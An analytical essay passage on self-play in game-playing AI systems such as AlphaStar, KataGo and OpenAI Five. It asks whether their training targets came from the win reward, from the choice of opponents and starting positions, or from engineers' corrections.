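AlphaStar's PFSP doesn't implement any of the three concepts exactly, since its target falls somewhere between the average and the worst case. Ficici's reasoning would imply that DeepMind had no grounds to expect steady progress on either, but training can still succeed without that guarantee. AlphaZero used a rule that cycles in rock-paper-scissors, yet it reached superhuman strength in three games.

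### Did the goal change, or only the practice?

A skeptic could say that this overcomplicates the matter, because the objective was always to win. A chess player who changes sparring partners still wants to win, and the engineers likewise changed only the examples the programs learned from. On this view, a weakness such as the ring is an ordinary gap in the training data, to be fixed with more and better data.

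KataGo's repair fits this description well, since KataGo learned to handle many rings by training from new starting positions, with no change to the reward or the opponent. The case also shows that J(π; m) omits the starting position, though the expected result depends on where games start as well as on who plays them.

Balduzzi and colleagues would accept the skeptic's view for purely transitive games, where changing m affects only how fast the learner improves. They would reject it for other games, where each opponent defines its own objective. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, more practice against rock will never make scissors the right answer. They describe self-play as posing and mastering a sequence of objectives instead of optimizing one specified in advance.

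AlphaStar's league offers a rough test of whether the reward alone determined how agents played. If it did, main agents and exploiters should have become similar, since both received the same reward for a win. They became very different, and cycles were far more common in trios that included an exploiter than in trios of main agents. The comparison is imperfect because exploiters often started over and only main agents earned extra reward for following human strategies. Still, a large part of the difference probably comes from matchmaking, which gave the two types different opponents.

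The skeptic has a good answer, at least for games where players can see enough of an opponent's plan that a single policy can include a reply to each strategy. In those games, learners trained on different mixes of opponents should end up with much the same skills, provided they train for long enough and each mix is varied enough.

This argument depends mostly on the condition "enough different opponents". KataGo's long training didn't teach it to judge rings, and more training with the same m and the same starting positions might not have helped much. Knowing which games the network practiced helps predict this failure, while knowing only that the objective was "winning" doesn't.

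The evidence also limits where Balduzzi and colleagues' argument applies. Their case for improving whole populations instead of single agents is strongest in purely cyclic games. If StarCraft, Stratego or Generals.io were close to purely cyclic, a single network could hardly have beaten nearly everyone, as the Generals.io program did with one fixed set of parameters. This doesn't contradict their theory, which allows for mixed games, but it suggests that strong play in these games has a large transitive part.

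Population methods can also produce narrow specialists like AlphaStar's exploiters. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that if every agent has a weakness that only a very specific trick can exploit, their own method may keep collecting such tricks. The population then grows more varied without any member learning much that works against other opponents. DeepMind avoided part of this problem by using its exploiters as practice partners and deploying only the main agents. It measured success by the strength of a single agent rather than that of the population.

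### What the engineers added

Engineers made many of the choices that shaped these programs because they watched them play and disliked what they saw. Examples include Roshan's random health in OpenAI Five's training, the hand-written rules in TStarBot-X and the extra starting positions in KataGo. None of these corrections came from the reward for winning, which suggests that the training was aimed partly at the engineers' own ideas of how the programs should play.

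Unlike the others, this view predicts that weaknesses will disappear when people notice them and care about them, and that the rest will stay. KataGo's history supports this, because the developers started work on the ring problem soon after researchers published an attack. The view also explains why OpenAI justified its randomized games by the variety of situations that arise against human opponents. Its agents could win their training games without that variety, but the developers wanted them to be able to handle human opponents.

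Rho and colleagues' robots are an extreme case. The robots learned by playing games such as sumo and boxing against their past versions. One network chose among five or six skills, and another carried out the chosen skill. The reward was for success in the games, plus a bonus for making the skills distinct, but the researchers wanted useful movements. After training, they removed the network that had learned to choose skills that won games, and let people choose the skills with a keyboard instead. People could then use the skills to get through mazes and push cubes, without further training.

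AlphaZero is an obvious problem for the view that most of the target lay outside the algorithm. It learned three games with nearly the same settings, and DeepMind's papers describe no corrections to its style during training. Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch, is also a problem for this view, because it easily beat the repeatedly adjusted OpenAI Five. Rerun inherited the final settings, so it benefited from earlier decisions, but nobody had to repeat the process that produced them.

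An adjustment also isn't always good evidence of what its author wanted, because some choices are accidental. Berner and colleagues write that they set many details of OpenAI Five, including some large ones, "for historical reasons" or after preliminary tests. They hardly changed the reward weights, because their first choice worked fairly well, and they kept lane assignments that turned out to have little benefit.
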